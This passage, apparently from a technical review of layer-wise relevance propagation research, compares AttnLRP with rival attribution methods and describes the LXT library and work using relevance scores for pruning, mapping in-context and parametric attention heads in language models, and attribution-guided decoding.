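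For their other finding, on ordinary transformers, You and colleagues compared attributions with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one token is removed. With the language model BERT on film-review sentences from the SST dataset, AttnLRP's correlation with these scores was 0.22 and CP-LRP's was 0.52. They blame AttnLRP's softmax rule, since skipping it helped most in the middle and later layers. On the longer reviews of the IMDB dataset, the two methods were almost level, at 0.25 and 0.26.

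However, leave-one-out is a questionable standard. In the same study's perturbation test on SST, AttnLRP had a gap of 0.83, CP-LRP 0.79 and leave-one-out 0.78. On IMDB, CP-LRP led with 6.75, followed by AttnLRP with 6.36 and leave-one-out with 3.14. If a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", removing either word alone may change little, so leave-one-out will underrate both. Disagreeing with it therefore doesn't prove an error, though the large difference on SST still needs an explanation.

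### How AttnLRP has compared since

Achtibat's own department published one of the more mixed results. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, tested whether attribution methods identify the right word in a grammar task. The model has to predict a singular or plural verb, so the subject of the sentence should be highly relevant. The table shows how often the subject was among the two most relevant tokens. ALTI-Logit, a rival method, also divides up the output score but doesn't trace it back through the feed-forward layers.

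| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |

AttnLRP performed far better than the other methods on Llama but worse than both CP-LRP and ALTI-Logit on GPT-2, and the same pattern appeared in larger versions of these models. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference, since the models have similar components.

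Comparisons from 2026 often find little difference between AttnLRP and CP-LRP. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), Tan, Zhang and colleagues examined 60 cases of language model errors, masking the most relevant tokens until the model dropped the wrong word. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with plain gradients, and they call the two LRP methods comparable. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) found that LRP was the most faithful approach for models of gene activity, but replacing AttnLRP's attention rule with an older one in one model gave nearly the same rankings (correlations of 0.946 and 0.999).

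Newer methods outperform AttnLRP in some settings. For models that reason about images and text, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) introduces VTRACE, which scored 0.603 on a test that restores the most relevant parts of the input first. AttnLRP scored 0.560, second of eight methods, on questions the model had answered correctly. *HiLRP* (2026) reports how often the strongest point of a heatmap falls on the right object. AttnLRP scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on eight image networks and had no score for two others. According to the same paper, Faithfulness Correlation, a popular measure, can't separate good explanations from bad ones on modern vision transformers, because these networks barely react when a region is removed, even an important one.

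### The LXT library

Achtibat's software for AttnLRP is LXT, short for "LRP eXplains Transformers". Its PyPI page, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, lists LLaMA 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers as supported in version 2.1. Support for Qwen 3 is experimental because relevance gathers on the first token. For GPT-2, the page recommends contrastive explanations, which explain why the model predicted one word instead of another.

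The LXT library contains two implementations. The original, from the 2024 paper, calculates relevance explicitly at each layer. The newer one, recommended for most users, uses a shortcut from Arras and colleagues. In a product, multiplying each factor by its gradient gives both factors the full relevance, so halving the gradients produces AttnLRP's equal split. The softmax rule needs no change. With a few such adjustments, PyTorch's ordinary gradient calculation yields the relevance scores. In tests by Arras and colleagues, the shortcut was 1.8 to 2 times as fast as LXT's original code on BERT and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama.

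The code is public under the BSD 3-clause licence, but LXT's documentation, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, states that LRP is patented and free only for "personal and scientific purposes". The standard licence text permits commercial use and doesn't mention patents, so the restriction must come from the patent. A hospital could use LXT to study its models for research, but a company selling a diagnostic product would first have to settle the patent question. This limits free use in healthcare and finance, the fields named in the impact statement.

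## What have Achtibat and his co-authors done with these methods?

Achtibat has co-authored seven more papers that apply attribution to other problems. Three examine image networks through the concepts those networks use. The other four use relevance scores to remove parts of a model, identify what its attention heads do, or choose its next word. He shares first authorship of the paper on attention heads, and colleagues led most of the rest.

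### Concepts in image networks

In 2023, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues applied CRP to segmentation networks, which assign every pixel to a class, and to object detectors, which draw a box around each object. ML Anthology lists their paper, *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection*, under that year's workshops at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. Context bias means that a network recognises an object partly by its surroundings. For example, a detector that relies on water to find boats may miss a boat on a trailer. Concept maps suit this problem because they can distinguish evidence in the object from evidence in the background.

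Dreyer and Achtibat followed this in 2024 with *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, which compares individual decisions with prototypes, typical examples of how a network uses concepts to recognise a class. With CRP alone, users have to read explanations one by one. Prototypes let them concentrate on predictions that rely on an unusual mix of concepts. But what is typical for the network may still be wrong. If most training pictures of a class carry the same watermark, for example, relying on that watermark will also count as typical.

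Achtibat's bibliography also includes *Explainable Concept Mappings of MRI*, a 2024 conference paper that looks for the concepts behind a network's classification of brain disease. Someone who can read brain scans still has to name the concepts.

### Deleting the parts a model can spare

Pruning makes a trained network smaller by deleting parts of it. In *Pruning By Explaining Revisited* (2024), Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues used LRP to choose which parts to delete. They ran a few reference images through a network and averaged the relevance of each filter, neuron or attention head. Then they deleted the parts whose average was closest to zero, without retraining the network. Starting with the parts with the most negative averages worked less well, since those also affect the output.

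The researchers searched for the combination of LRP rules that best preserved accuracy as they deleted more and more of a network. Their main tests used an easy task, in which networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes had to tell only three apart. With the tuned rules, they could delete 66% of a vision transformer's attention heads and keep 95% of its original accuracy, compared with 47% when they chose heads at random and 39% when they used Integrated Gradients. For the filters of a ResNet-50, they could delete 45% with the tuned rules, 5% at random and 15% with Integrated Gradients. On all 1,000 classes they could delete far less, about 20% of the transformer's heads or neurons and only a couple of percent of two smaller image networks.

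The rules that make good heatmaps were not always good for pruning. AttnLRP's settings for vision transformers reached only 51% of the heads, while LRP-ε, a version close to the plain rule and known for noisy heatmaps, reached 64%. The researchers suspect that relevance is less noisy in the middle of a network than at the pixels, and that summing it over a whole component removes some of the remaining noise. A good score on heatmap tests is therefore weak evidence that a method ranks heads and neurons well.

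An independent test of the pruning criterion gave mixed results. In *C-SWAP*, Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025), from the technology company Thales, scored pruning methods by the area under the accuracy curve as they deleted more of each network. The LRP criterion scored 65.6 on a ResNet-18, far above random deletion at 25.0. On a ResNet-50 it scored 18.2, below random deletion at 30.8, and on a vision transformer it was only slightly ahead, at 36.9 against 34.2. The rival method they proposed scored 72.1, 80.3 and 68.1 on the same networks.

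Bauvin and colleagues point out that earlier LRP work masked neurons, whereas they physically removed them. In a network with shortcut connections, removing one neuron requires removing weights elsewhere, which LRP's ranking does not account for. That may explain part of the poor result on ResNet-50, although ResNet-18 has shortcuts too. Unlike masking, physical removal also makes a network smaller and faster in practice.

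### From compression to correction

*Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to language models and to individual weights. The effect of the pruning depends on the reference text. The method uses general text to find weights the model can do without, examples of one task to find the circuit (the small part of the model that performs that task), and examples of bad behaviour to find what to delete to suppress it.

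To test LRP for compression, the researchers deleted half the weights in three Llama models, using 128 passages of web text as a reference. They compared it with Wanda, a method that needs less computation and scores weights by their size and the activations they receive. Wanda did slightly better on five of six measures. On Llama-2-7B, average accuracy over a range of tasks fell from 59.7% to 55.9% with Wanda and 54.7% with LRP. Simply deleting the smallest weights lowered it to 51.3%. According to the paper, LRP overtakes Wanda when it has more reference text. Even so, these results give little reason to prefer LRP, given the extra computation it needs. Current hardware also benefits less from removing scattered weights than from removing whole units.

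LRP was better than Wanda or gradients at isolating a circuit. The researchers tested this on OPT-125M, a small language model, using sentences such as "After Anna and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to", which the model should complete with "Anna". As they deleted weights, LRP preserved this ability with fewer weights left than the other two methods did. LRP can also score a whole attention head, which Wanda can't. But the test covered only one small model and one task, which researchers often use for such tests because they already know much about it.

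To make the same model less toxic, Hatefi and colleagues collected 93 prompts that had led to highly toxic replies. They compared each neuron's relevance on these prompts with its relevance on ordinary text, then deleted 100 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, that were much more relevant to the toxic replies. Average toxicity fell, and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, did not get worse on Wikipedia articles. Deleting about 7,000 individual weights similarly reduced repetitive replies.

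The researchers measured the prompt-by-prompt toxicity results on the same 93 prompts they used to choose the neurons, and the effect varied between prompts. Tests on new prompts would better show whether the correction generalises. Perplexity can also miss serious damage. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) found that pruning reasoning models by their attribution to the answer token destroyed their reasoning accuracy while barely changing perplexity. Those were different models, so the finding doesn't refute the toxicity result, but it is a good reason to test a corrected model on more than Wikipedia text.

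### A map of attention heads

When a user supplies a document along with a question, a language model can answer from the document or from what it learned in training. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (2025), Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues investigated which attention heads are responsible for each. In one example, a document describes Mike Tyson as a New York firefighter and the question is what he has worked as. The model answers "firefighter" if it follows the document and "boxer" if it relies on what it learned in training.

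The researchers applied AttnLRP to three models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, each with seven to nine billion parameters. They used NQ-Swap, a set of questions paired with documents that contain a false answer, and measured how relevant each attention head was when the model gave that answer. They also asked questions without a document and measured each head's relevance to the correct answer. A head's score is its average relevance in the first test minus its average in the second. They labelled the 100 heads with the highest scores "in-context heads" and the 100 with the lowest "parametric heads", meaning heads that draw on knowledge stored in the model's parameters.

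To check the labels, they switched off heads in Llama 3.1 and measured recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the model's reply. Switching off 20 heads of the type the task called for reduced recall by 14% to 64%, depending on the dataset and whether the model was given a document. Switching off 100 reduced it by 44% to 69%, while switching off random heads made almost no difference. The heads also mattered on TriviaQA, a dataset that was not used to select them. Removing 20 in-context heads did about as much harm as removing 100 heads chosen by an earlier method based on attention weights, which suggests that relevance is a better basis for choosing heads.

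Switching off parametric heads barely affected answers from documents, but switching off in-context heads also harmed answers given without a document. Kahardipraja and colleagues concluded that some in-context heads process the question itself. They therefore examined how each head's relevance was distributed across the prompt. The heads with the most relevance on the question are "task heads", and those with the most on the answer in the document are "retrieval heads". In Llama 3.1, relevance to the question peaked in the middle layers and relevance to the answer peaked later.

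The researchers then tried to trigger each function artificially:

- For task heads, they recorded the heads' outputs on a question and inserted them while the model processed a biography with no question. The model then answered the missing question.
- For parametric heads, they transferred outputs from a text about one person to a question about another. In one case, outputs recorded on Albert Einstein led the model to call Mike Tyson a physicist.
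- For retrieval heads, they hid the title of a poem in a biography and increased the heads' attention to it, so that the model copied the title.

The table shows recall for the information that each intervention was meant to produce, with the result for randomly chosen heads in brackets.

| Model | Task heads | Parametric heads | Retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 94.8% (18.0%) | 38.8% (6.7%) | 93.5% (15.9%) |
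| Mistral v0.3 | 88.5% (9.5%) | 44.0% (13.0%) | 97.0% (8.6%) |
| Gemma 2 | 88.0% (7.5%) | 34.8% (6.8%) | 87.4% (3.9%) |

This is stronger evidence than the ice bear experiment in the AttnLRP paper, because here the researchers compared their chosen heads with random ones. The results for parametric heads are much weaker than the others. Feed-forward layers may hold part of the missing knowledge, and the paper leaves open how they work with the heads.

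Other research broadly supports the map. *AttnComp* (2025) found middle-layer heads that attend more to relevant evidence in the same Llama model and in a Mistral and a Qwen model. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models and compared heads that encode the task demonstrated by a prompt's examples with heads that find and copy earlier tokens. Learning from examples depended mainly on the first kind. The two kinds resemble the task and retrieval heads, though the study concerns prompts with worked examples rather than documents.

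Kahardipraja and colleagues also used the retrieval heads to trace where an answer came from. They trained a linear classifier on the heads' outputs to tell whether the first token of an answer came from the document or from stored knowledge. It scored between 94% and 98% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. The heads' attention was on the right place in the document in 97% of cases for Llama, 96% for Mistral and 84% for Gemma. An ordinary AttnLRP heatmap was more accurate, at 98%, 99% and 96% for the same three models, but it needs an extra backward pass.

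Such a tool could warn users when an answer has no basis in the document they supplied. However, the researchers trained the classifier on documents with false answers, which contradict the model's knowledge. In everyday use, documents often agree with what the model knows, and the model may draw on both. The experiment doesn't show how the classifier would label answers in those cases.

### Choosing the next word by its attribution

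*Attribution-Guided Decoding* (Komorowski, Golimblevskaia and colleagues, 2025) applies attribution while a model is generating text, whereas the methods described so far explain or alter a model before or after it does so. The paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. In May 2026, it was the only 2026 publication ML Anthology listed for Achtibat.

Software normally picks a language model's most probable next token or draws one at random. Attribution-Guided Decoding keeps up to five of the most probable tokens, leaving out any with a probability below 5%. It runs an AttnLRP backward pass for each candidate and adds up the relevance that falls on a region the user chose, such as the instruction in the prompt. It then picks the candidate with the highest total as the next token.

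In the paper's example, the user wants a description of Edinburgh that includes the word "royal". When the model gets to what the city is famous for, "festival" is the most probable next word. "Royal" is also a candidate and depends more on the instruction, so the software selects it. The method can also help to avoid forbidden words, since these tend to receive negative relevance from the instruction.

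Checking every token is slow and can make the text worse, so the researchers also tested a version that checks only the tokens where the model is uncertain, roughly one in five, and otherwise picks the most probable token. They compared both versions with context-aware decoding, a rival method that contrasts the model's predictions with and without the instruction. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of replies that met every instruction, followed by a quality score from another language model.

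| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token | 66.0 / 81.3 | 63.2 / 74.1 | 84.7 / 82.3 |
| Context-aware decoding | 73.9 / 72.6 | 67.3 / 67.4 | 81.0 / 73.2 |
| Attribution at every token | 79.1 / 73.2 | 70.1 / 67.4 | 86.0 / 78.4 |
| Attribution when uncertain | 74.5 / 76.4 | 70.4 / 70.6 | 86.7 / 81.4 |

The method made all three models follow instructions more often, but the quality of their text fell. One task asked for a riddle about embroidery with the words "afternoon" and "distressed" and no commas. Ordinary decoding left out "distressed". Attribution at every token produced one long run-on sentence, while the selective version followed the instructions and remained grammatical.

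The paper also multiplies the two figures to balance instruction-following against quality. On this measure, the gain from attribution at every token was small for Llama (from 53.7 to 57.9), and Gemma's score fell from 69.7 to 67.4. A simpler attribution method, which multiplies each input by its gradient, matched LRP's 57.9 on Llama, and its selective version reached 72.5 on Gemma, against 70.6 for LRP. LRP's advantage is therefore in getting models to follow instructions. The quality scores cover only replies that met every instruction, which may be the easier cases, so they slightly favour methods that are less effective at this.

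LRP's advantage was clearer in longer conversations. On SysBench, a benchmark with five turns per conversation, the selective version of LRP raised Llama's score for following the initial instructions over consecutive turns from 26.0% to 33.9%, compared with 32.3% for context-aware decoding and 27.2% for the selective gradient version.

The chosen region can also be a set of attention heads, for which the researchers used the Atlas. When Llama had to answer without a document, they favoured tokens that relied on parametric heads. Recall rose from 34.6% to 39.6% on HotPotQA, whose questions require several facts, but only from 81.4% to 82.4% on TriviaQA, and it fell from 63.6% to 63.0% on Natural Questions. With a document, favouring tokens that relied on in-context heads raised recall on all three datasets. Using the document's text as the region worked even better, raising recall from 52.4%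 to 59.8% on HotPotQA. Recall doesn't fall when a correct answer comes with false statements, so these figures are only partial evidence of fewer hallucinations.

The method can't select a word that is not among the model's candidates, and users have to choose a suitable region for each task. It also needs up to five backward passes for a single token. The researchers suggest looking for less compute-intensive substitutes for full attribution and replacing whole heads with more specific circuits.
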